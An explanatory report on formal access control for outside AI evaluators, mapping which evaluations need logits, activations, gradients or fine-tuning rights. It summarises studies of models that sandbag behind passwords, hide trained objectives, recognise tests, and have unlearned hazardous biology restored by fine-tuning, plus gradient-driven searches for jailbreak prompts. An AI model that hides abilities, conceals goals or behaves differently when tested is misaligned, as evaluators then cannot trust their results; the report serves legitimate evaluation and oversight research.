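# Formal access control for outside AI evaluators: weights, activations and fine-tuning rights

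## Evaluators, model internals and the basic terms of access control

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data or program. An AI developer needs it when an evaluator, meaning a person or organisation outside the company, tests a private model or checks the company's claims about its safety. The evaluator has to inspect what it vouches for, but opening a model to inspection puts the developer's most valuable asset at risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, calls for access deep enough to support an auditor's conclusions and secure enough to reassure the company. It reports that, as of January 2026, developers that let outsiders see non-public information typically did so under bespoke contracts whose terms were rarely public.

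Views differ somewhat on which asset is most valuable. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that stronger access brings an auditor closer to rebuilding the system from scratch, and that the training procedure is arguably more valuable intellectual property than the finished model. Theft of the finished model is still the more immediate loss, because the thief can run it the same day.

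A computer can only enforce rules about particular operations on particular data, so a ban on theft that takes one sentence in a contract has to be translated into such rules. The first step towards a formal policy is to name the data.

### What is inside a model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (2026), presented a complete one in 200 lines of Python. It trains on 32,000 names, then generates new ones letter by letter. The model has a vocabulary of 27 tokens (the 26 letters and a boundary marker), processes at most 16 tokens at a time and contains 4,192 parameters, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide.

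Those 4,192 numbers are the weights. Training produced them, and they stay the same from one query to the next. Anyone who has the weights and the code has a complete copy of the model.

Suppose a user enters "emm" and wants the next letter. The program turns each letter into a list of 16 numbers and passes the lists through a layer of arithmetic that uses the weights. The intermediate results are activations. They belong to this one input, and a different name gives different activations. At the end the program combines the last list with more of the weights to get 27 scores, one for each possible next token. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities,

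pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all 27 tokens. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of pᵢ, which equals zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the log-probabilities unchanged, so the logits carry slightly more information. The program then draws one letter at random according to the probabilities, and an ordinary user sees only that letter.

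During training the program also knows the right answer. Its loss is the negative log-probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that guesses evenly among 27 tokens has a loss of log 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the figure falls to about 2.37, according to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a teaching page on the code, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in eleven for the right letter. The gradient shows how to get there. It consists of one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A training step shifts every weight a little against its gradient:

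w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with L for the loss and η for the size of the step. (Microgpt uses a refinement of this rule called Adam.) Fine-tuning means continuing such steps on new data after the main training is over. If someone fine-tuned microgpt on Welsh names, the result would be another set of 4,192 numbers, a derived model with habits of its own.

| Item | In microgpt | What reading it gives | What changing it does |
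|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4,192 numbers, the same for every input | A copy of the model | Produces a derived model; fine-tuning is the usual way |
| Activations | 16 numbers per letter at each main stage, new for every input | A view of how the model represents the input | Alters the computation midway and leaves the weights alone |
| Logits and log-probabilities | 27 of each per prediction | The model's preferences among all tokens, including those it did not choose | Alters which token comes out |
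| Gradients | 4,192 numbers for a given loss | The direction in which to push weights or inputs | Rarely a goal in itself; the evaluator chooses the loss instead |

A developer can let an evaluator change a model's weights without letting the evaluator read them. To do this, the developer can run the fine-tuning on its own servers and let the evaluator query the result.

### Black, grey and white boxes

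Most writing on evaluator access classifies it by colour, using a scheme borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted the scheme to AI and added two categories, de facto white-box and outside-the-box access. The paper defines the five categories as follows.

- Black-box access lets an evaluator design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs.
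- Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as input embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for the input tokens), neuron activations or sampling probabilities.
- White-box access is full access to the system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.
- De facto white-box access lets an evaluator run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy its parameters.
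- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access is independent of black-, grey- and white-box access. An evaluator might read every training document without ever querying the model, or have the weights but know nothing about the training data.

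The scheme works well for Casper and colleagues' purpose, which was to make auditors state what kind of access their conclusions rest on, but it is too coarse to serve as a policy. Grey-box access to microgpt, for example, could mean one log-probability per query. It could also mean all the activations for a full context of 16 letters, which is 16 × 16 = 256 numbers at each point in the network. Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access as a very light shade of grey, so the term covers everything from a single number to any computation short of copying the model. Their text counts neuron activations as grey-box information, but their summary table lists interpretability work, which depends on activations, as impossible with grey-box access. They explain that the column represents a common case, sampling probabilities, and that many greys are possible. That explanation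 is enough for a reader, but software that has to answer a request for activations needs a more exact definition.

Papers can also classify the same privilege differently. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box access and reserves white-box access for fine-tuning with a custom loss function. Casper is an author of both papers. A developer that promised "grey-box access" could therefore satisfy one definition and breach the other while providing the same access.

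Another weakness is that a colour describes the kind of access but not which model the evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues list under black-box access the use of a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the right to switch off the safety classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. They warn elsewhere that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. For that danger, black-box access to the helpful-only version is riskier than grey-box access to the log-probabilities of the version already on sale.

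The privileges also cannot be ranked on a single scale. Access to weights ranks above access to log-probabilities because, as Cen and Alur point out, anyone who holds the weights can compute log-probabilities from them. But an evaluator who may fine-tune a model and see only its text output cannot read log-probabilities directly, and one who may only read log-probabilities cannot fine-tune, so a developer cannot choose between these two arrangements by asking which gives more access.

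Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, based on the colours, to help companies, evaluators and policymakers communicate. The levels are reasonable for that purpose, but a policy has to specify individual privileges. A privilege is one permitted operation on one object, such as reading the activations of layer 40 of a given model. A grant is the set of privileges that an evaluator receives, with its conditions and expiry.

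### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

Computer security has had standard terms for describing access since the early 1970s. A subject is a user or a program that runs for a user. An object is what the subject tries to use, and an operation is what the subject tries to do with it. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, gives processes as the standard example of subjects, files as objects, and reading and writing as operations. This literature was not written with AI evaluators in mind, but its terms are easy to apply to them. For example, the subject could be the evaluator's test script, the object the set of activations at layer 40, and the operation "read".

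*Access Control Policy and Implementation Guides*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates policy from mechanism. A policy is a high-level requirement about who may have access to what under which circumstances. A mechanism enforces the policy by handling access requests. An access control model, as distinct from an AI model, sits between the two and is a formal description precise enough to analyze. The separation is useful because a developer may have a sound policy but enforce it badly, or have a policy with a gap that faithful enforcement won't fix.

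*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic account of enforcement. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence at the time was to keep outsiders away from the machine, which does nothing against a malicious user who is authorised to log in. Nearly all evaluators are honest, but those working on a developer's servers also have authorised access, and they often run their own programs.

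Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson gave a Honeywell operating system called GCOS III as an example of a design that falls short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but this check lapsed whenever the system's supervisor program acted on the user's behalf. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor did not solve the problem, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

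By analogy, the check on evaluator access is better placed in a small gateway in front of the software that serves a large model than in that software itself. This works only if every request for logits, activations or training steps goes through the gateway. One forgotten debugging port that returns activations directly would defeat it. Anderson acknowledged that the idea assumes the system can identify its users, the building is secure and nobody taps the lines. The gateway also cannot control what evaluators remember from the access they were given.

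### Least privilege and need-to-know

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. Several restate Anderson's requirements more generally. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, and complete mediation means checking every access. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses whatever no rule permits, so a forgotten case leads to a complaint instead of a leak. Open design means that security depends on keeping the keys secret, not the mechanism, so an evaluator could be allowed to read the policy that binds it. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people, which is an obvious safeguard for any export of weights. Least common mechanism means that users share as little machinery as possible, because anything shared may become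 a channel between them. Two rival evaluators, for instance, should not share a store of cached results. Psychological acceptability means that the controls must be easy enough for people to use correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard the principles as absolute rules, and a design that violates one may still be acceptable after careful review.

The remaining principle, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can only do what the privileges allow. They added that the principle reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse. The modern US definition, in NIST's *least privilege* entry, explicitly includes processes that act on behalf of users. An evaluator's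 test script should therefore hold only the privileges needed for that test, even if the organisation has negotiated many more.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military rule of need-to-know as an example of least privilege. The two are related but govern different things. In the United States, a person may see classified information only if an official has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need to know that particular information. NIST's *need-to-know* entry defines this need as a determination that a prospective recipient requires specific classified information for an authorised government function. A colonel cleared for top secret material therefore has no right to browse it.

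Least privilege limits what a party can do, while need-to-know limits what it learns, by whatever route the information arrives. An evaluator with a fine-tuning right that its test does not require violates least privilege even if it never learns a secret, because it can produce a harmful derived model. An evaluator that has only the access its test requires can still violate need-to-know by sending activations to a colleague on another project who does not need them. The reference monitor would not prevent this, because every request it checked was legitimate.

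### Three questions for a grant

A formal grant must specify which operations the evaluator may perform and on which objects. For example, it might allow the evaluator to read the log-probabilities of the next token from version 3 of the model. The term "grey-box access" is too vague because it specifies neither the operations nor the objects. The test should determine which privileges are granted, so the developer and evaluator first have to know which privileges each test requires.

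The grant also has to specify where the results, and anything computed from them, may go. Saltzer and Schroeder described this as putting strings on information. Their example was a taxpayer who wants to stop an adviser from passing on income details to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete. An evaluator's case is harder than the taxpayer's because the evaluator's job is to publish something. The rule has to let the evaluator publish a failure rate but not the activations behind it.

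Finally, the grant needs an end. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators have too little time, since a short engagement leaves no room to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Security engineers want access to lapse as soon as the task that justified it is done, because longer access means more exposure. An expiry date alone doesn't resolve either concern. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when an owner withdraws access to a file someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may ruin the work. The grant therefore has to specify in advance whether a fine-tuning run still in progress at expiry must stop, and who keeps the partly trained model.

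## Evaluations that need logits, activations or gradients

Many evaluations need no access to a model's internals. To score a model on a benchmark, an evaluator sends in the questions and compares the replies with the answer key. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests works the same way. The evaluator may need an unusual version of the model or a very large number of queries, but only has to send text and read the replies.

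Other tests use the model's logits, activations or gradients. Before granting access, a developer has to know which of these values the test uses, how few it needs, and whether a test with less access would give the same answer. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, text-only methods often did as well as internal ones or better, which weakens the case for deeper access.

### Log-probabilities and more precise scores

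Charnock and colleagues list lower variance among the benefits of log-probabilities. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question with probability p. An evaluator who samples K answers and counts the correct ones gets an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/K. For p = 0.6 and ten samples, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the log-probability of the correct letter gets p itself from one query. Over a benchmark of n questions, the variance of the average score is

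Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK),

where the first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of answers. Log-probabilities remove only the second term. If the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, that term is zero anyway and they gain nothing.

Log-probabilities save the most sampling when an event is rare. If a model gives one particular harmful reply once in a million attempts, an evaluator would need around a million samples to see it. An evaluator who supplies the reply can instead compute its probability in a single pass by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, although the result covers only that exact wording.

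The evaluator needs only permission to read the log-probabilities of tokens it names. For a four-option question, that means four numbers, not one for every token in the vocabulary. Without this permission, the evaluator can usually get the same precision by drawing more samples. The permission saves fewer samples when a model reasons at length before answering, as current models often do. The probability of the final letter then depends on the preceding reasoning, so the evaluator still has to sample many chains of reasoning and average over them.

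### Gradients and the search for failures

An evaluator looking for prompts that make a model misbehave can guess, or can let the model's own gradients guide the search. The evaluator picks a target reply, such as the opening words of an answer to a dangerous request, and uses its negative log-probability as the loss L. The gradient here has one number for each number in the prompt's embeddings (in microgpt, 16 per letter) instead of one for each weight. Replacing a token with embedding e by another with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

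(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

The program ranks possible replacements by this estimate, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats.

Casper and colleagues sorted such searches by the signal they use. Manual attacks and transfer attacks need only queries. In a transfer attack, the evaluator develops prompts on an open model and tries them on the closed one. Some automated searches use output probabilities, some use gradients, and others alter activations directly. They argue that gradient and activation methods find failures more efficiently, and that a model which resists them deserves more confidence. Their argument is based on a review of the literature up to early 2024, so it does not measure how much gradients would help an auditor of a current model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that unusual gradient patterns can point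 to a backdoor (a hidden trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour), and that gradients can show which parts of an input most influenced a decision.

For all of these, the evaluator needs gradients of a loss it chooses, taken with respect to the input rather than the weights. The developer could instead run the search itself and return the prompts it found. The evaluator could check each prompt by submitting it to the model, but if the search found nothing, the evaluator would have to trust the developer's report.

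The best controlled evidence on gradients concerns how inputs influence decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each copy learned its own hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from one to four of an input's ten fields. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields, and a third got no training in explanation. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the others. The percentages it got right were as follows.

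| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Four other internal tools (range) | 73.3–74.9 | 70.7–73.5 | 74.9–75.5 |
| (No agent) A program that knows the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

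Gradients helped, but when the model gave truthful explanations of its decisions, asking it worked better. The program in the last row had no internal access but knew what form the rule took, and against models with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of the best gradient method. More queries also substituted for internal access. With only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching led by about ten points where the model gave no explanation or a false one, but the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

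The other internal tools failed because their scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, rather than whether that field mattered to the rule. One of them, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer to logits as if they came from the last layer. The field's identity accounted for 47% of the variance in logit lens scores, and whether the field mattered to the rule added about 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

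Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. For an ideal predictor, the gain in accuracy from W is at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures what W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already do. If the explanation gives the rule away, the bound is zero. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large commercial model, but it does say what an evaluator requesting a privilege ought to argue, namely that the internal numbers would reveal something the text cannot.

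### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind computes a score w · h + b from an activation vector h, with w and b fitted to examples. To build a probe for deception, an evaluator can instruct the model to play an honest character in some prompts and a dishonest one in others, record the activations, and fit w to tell the two apart. The probe then scores the model's activations during the real test.

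*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a difficult test of such probes by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team fine-tuned five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits. A blue team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models from transcripts, varied prompts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly.

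Most of the blue team's mistakes came from the text-based evidence. The red team had trained one sandbagging model, Cedar, to imitate a weaker model, and Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Varied prompts raised the scores of honest models as much as Cedar's. The probe gave Cedar clearly elevated deception scores on many benchmarks, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them. Later analysis showed that these scores fell when the password unlocked the model.

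The team had reasons to doubt its probe. The red team had given an honest model called Baobab a habit of using double negatives in order to set off the probe, and it did. Another honest model looked deceptive because the team had calibrated the probe on too few ordinary conversations. The probe did not work at all on Oak, the second sandbagger, but the team noticed this when it told Oak to underperform and the probe's score did not rise. All of these models had been deliberately altered, so the trial resembles an audit of a developer that wants to deceive. Accidental sandbagging could be easier or harder to find.

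The blue team used activations from a middle layer and the final layer on its own prompts, and took the same readings from a reference model it knew to be honest. An access grant for this test has to name both models. A developer could compute the probe scores on its own servers and return those instead of the activations, sending one number per token rather than thousands. A single score per reply would not be enough, because the double negatives showed up only in the scores of individual tokens.

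A developer can also use activations to choose which transcripts to review. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company flagged training transcripts with extreme activations of certain features and found episodes of manipulation and of bypassed security. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.) The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector into many components, few of them active at once. To repeat this, an outside evaluator would need the training transcripts as well as the right to read activations, plus either the developer's autoencoder or enough activations to train one.

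### Writing activations to change the sense of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, in which case the result is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested. The suite's scenarios invited the model to commit blackmail or attempt murder. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic expected the model to have been aware of the test even when it didn't say so. Forkast reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests can establish.

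The simplest check, though a crude one, is to count remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Activations can reveal awareness that the model doesn't state. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

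Reading activations can establish that the model knows. Finding out what it would do if it did not know requires changing them. The usual method, steering, starts from two sets of prompts, some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary use. The difference between their average activations at a chosen layer gives a direction v. While the model writes its reply, the program replaces each activation vector h at that layer by

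h − αv,

where α sets the strength.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments of this sort, which inhibited the model's representations of being tested, both in single scenarios with a built-in temptation and in longer simulated audits. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Mythos's activations and then studied the effect of suppressing it. The blogger pytholic writes that Claude Opus 4.6 stopped mentioning the test after steering. This is weak evidence that the model was no longer aware of the test, since the direction v may represent only the tendency to talk about it. In all these cases, the developer steered its own model.

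An outside evaluator would need to write activations at one layer during generation, but would not strictly need to read any. The evaluator could submit the two sets of prompts and a value for α, and the developer's server could compute v, apply it and return only text. Without reading activations, however, the evaluator could not check that v represents test awareness rather than, say, a formal tone. Steering with a random vector of the same length would at least show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Fuzzing, which adds random noise to activations, also requires writing them but not reading them. Taylor and colleagues tried it after their game had ended and got ambiguous results.

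Without write access, an evaluator can make its scenarios more realistic so that the model is less likely to detect the test. If the model detects it anyway but its output doesn't show this, the evaluator cannot tell.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a secret objective and challenge others to find it. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed had only API access. The other teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result, though often cited in favour of internal access, cannot separate the effects of the two. The game also involved only one model and four teams.

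Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game thousands of times. They made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to reveal it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

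With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked on text. The agent found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs when the model continued raw text with no chat format, 53.2% when the model wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the model continued a reply whose first words were already written (prefilling). These figures depended on a helper model that generated many varied inputs. When the agent had to think up its own inputs, the same techniques did no better than chat.

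Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points. Steering towards honesty reduced success the most, to 22.3% overall, because steered models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed the false leads.

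The agent could not always tell which tool output to ignore, and it also missed good evidence. An ideal auditor could never do worse with an extra tool, since it could ignore the output. When the agent audited a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. The autoencoder helped more on a model with a bias against AI regulation, where it raised the agent's successes from one to eight out of 16. Text completion and prefilling, each used with the helper, raised them to 15.

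An earlier paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), found a similar ranking for concealed facts in models trained to act on a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. When a small auditor model questioned them directly, prefilling and writing the user's turn uncovered the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders beat the baseline but were less effective. No method reliably uncovered the secret word.

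Cywiński and colleagues attribute the internal tools' weaker results to refusals. A model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, and then its activations do not contain it. Prefilling forces the model to use the secret. On ordinary questions, where the model was already using the secret, the internal tools gave the auditor a clear advantage over reading the reply alone.

The winning techniques count as black-box because they use only text, but they can't be run in an ordinary chat window. The evaluator has to control the exact token sequence, including the start of the model's reply and the markers that separate speakers. This control is the first privilege to request for audits of this kind, and granting it exposes no activations or weights.

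### Altered models and natural behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, called model organisms, and the method of alteration can distort the comparison in either direction. Narrow fine-tuning may leave a conspicuous trace in the activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word and gender models only on the relevant conversations, which made internal tools unrealistically good at finding the word. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

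Fine-tuning can also damage a model so much that tools for reading its internals seem less effective than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that chat quality in 80 of the *Pando* models had dropped to 86% of the original model's. They retrained all 80 on the same hidden rules by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability, so damage from fine-tuning may partly explain its failure in *Pando*. In a second collection of 19 altered models, the logit lens also did better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

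*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out odd replies and edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

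A second agent then had to predict, from the original exchange, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three activation-reading tools that had succeeded in earlier auditing games did not improve its predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a weak auditor is an unlikely explanation. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it. They did not test steering, because writing to activations would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the agent had to predict.

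Evaluators did not need internal access to answer these questions, whether or not the tools were weak, because anyone who can query the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. A full investigation cost one or two dollars. Internal access was also unnecessary for the *Pando* models whose explanations of their own behavior were truthful.

The argument for internal access is stronger where editing the prompt cannot settle the question. Cedar's activations revealed information that its transcripts did not. A model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested is a similar case, and Karvonen and colleagues say a tool would be most valuable in cases like this. A tool is also hardest to check here, and they note that Anthropic hedged most such findings in its system cards. An evaluator who requests activations for this reason should therefore also request the means to validate the tool, such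 as control prompts and a reference model.

The table lists the smallest privileges that suffice for each task. Every row assumes that the evaluator can query the model.

| Task | Sufficient privileges | Cheaper substitute | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | Queries only | None needed | Strong |
| Precise scores on short answers; chance of one exact reply | Read log-probabilities of tokens that the evaluator names | More samples, except for very rare replies | Strong, from simple statistics; smaller benefit if the model reasons first |
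| Search for prompts that cause failures | Read gradients with respect to the input, for a chosen loss | Prompts developed on open models; a search run by the developer | Moderate; a literature review by Casper and colleagues |
| Finding which inputs drive a decision | Read gradients with respect to the input | More queries; edited prompts; the model's explanation, if truthful | Moderate; gains of 3 to 5 points on small altered models (Zhong and colleagues) |
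| Detecting hidden abilities with a probe | Read activations at one or two layers, on the tested model and a reference model | Probe scores for each token, computed by the developer | Limited; one clear signal and several false alarms on altered models (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Testing whether awareness of a test changes behaviour | Write activations at one layer; read them to check the direction | More realistic scenarios; counts of remarks about testing | Limited; developers' own experiments, with no known right answer |
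| Audit for a hidden objective or concealed knowledge | Control the exact tokens of the prompt, including the start of the reply | Ordinary chat, with lower success | Moderate; altered models only (Sheshadri and colleagues; Cywiński and colleagues) |
| Explaining behaviour seen in ordinary use | Queries with edited prompts | None needed | Moderate; two unaltered models (Karvonen and colleagues) |
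| Tests that retrain the model | Fine-tune, then query the derived model | See the next section | See the next section |

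## Evaluations that need the right to fine-tune

A model may not show an ability it has, because it refuses the request, imitates a weaker model or misreads the question. Prompting gives only a lower bound on what such a model can do, because the evaluator may not have found the best prompt. An evaluator with the right to fine-tune can instead train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and test the copy.

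### Abilities that a model has but does not show

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to answer well. A reasonable prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator, for example, but may not supply the ability by including a French–English dictionary.

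The researchers tested whether fine-tuning can recover hidden abilities by training models of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On code and maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution. Poor examples limited the recovery, however many were used. Locked models trained on answers from the weak model Llama 7B ended up better than Llama 7B, but often performed far worse than they did with the password.

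An evaluator who cannot write good answers may still be able to recognise them. In one version of the experiment, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the program trained it on the best 64, and the cycle ran 50 times. This recovered most of the coding ability. It worked less well on maths, where the locked model rarely wrote a correct solution, so the program had little to reward. The same problem could arise with a model whose hidden skill exceeds that of the people testing it. Training on demonstrations is still the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

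Fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions per method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested each model with five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed activations or weights. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best version from each of four of the methods, compared with 25% for guessing.

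| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Fine-tuning was especially effective, although each run used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR was the most resistant, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluent text.

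These results also matter for models that the public can reach only through text. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited to one small model and its descendants.

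### Latent and taught abilities

Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, so a sceptic could object that the training retaught the material. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, for example, training on one demonstration of a won game of tic-tac-toe taught most models to score close to perfect. The opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves.

The control experiment is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made such models by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. If Llama's unlearned versions had lost the knowledge, 16 steps should not have brought it back. The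 two studies used different base models and training data, so the ratio between the step counts means little. But within *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training.

An evaluator will rarely have such a control for a commercial model, since the developer would have to train a second model without the ability. A weaker reference model is easier to get. In the auditing game, training on one demonstration raised the honest reference model's score by 10 points on part of a reasoning benchmark, so a gain of that size on a suspect model would have been poor evidence that it was hiding anything.

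Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, record the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. They add up these losses and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

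Here ℓ is the loss on question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average loss of the finished model θ* on new examples. If losses are measured in bits, the result estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model learned from the data.

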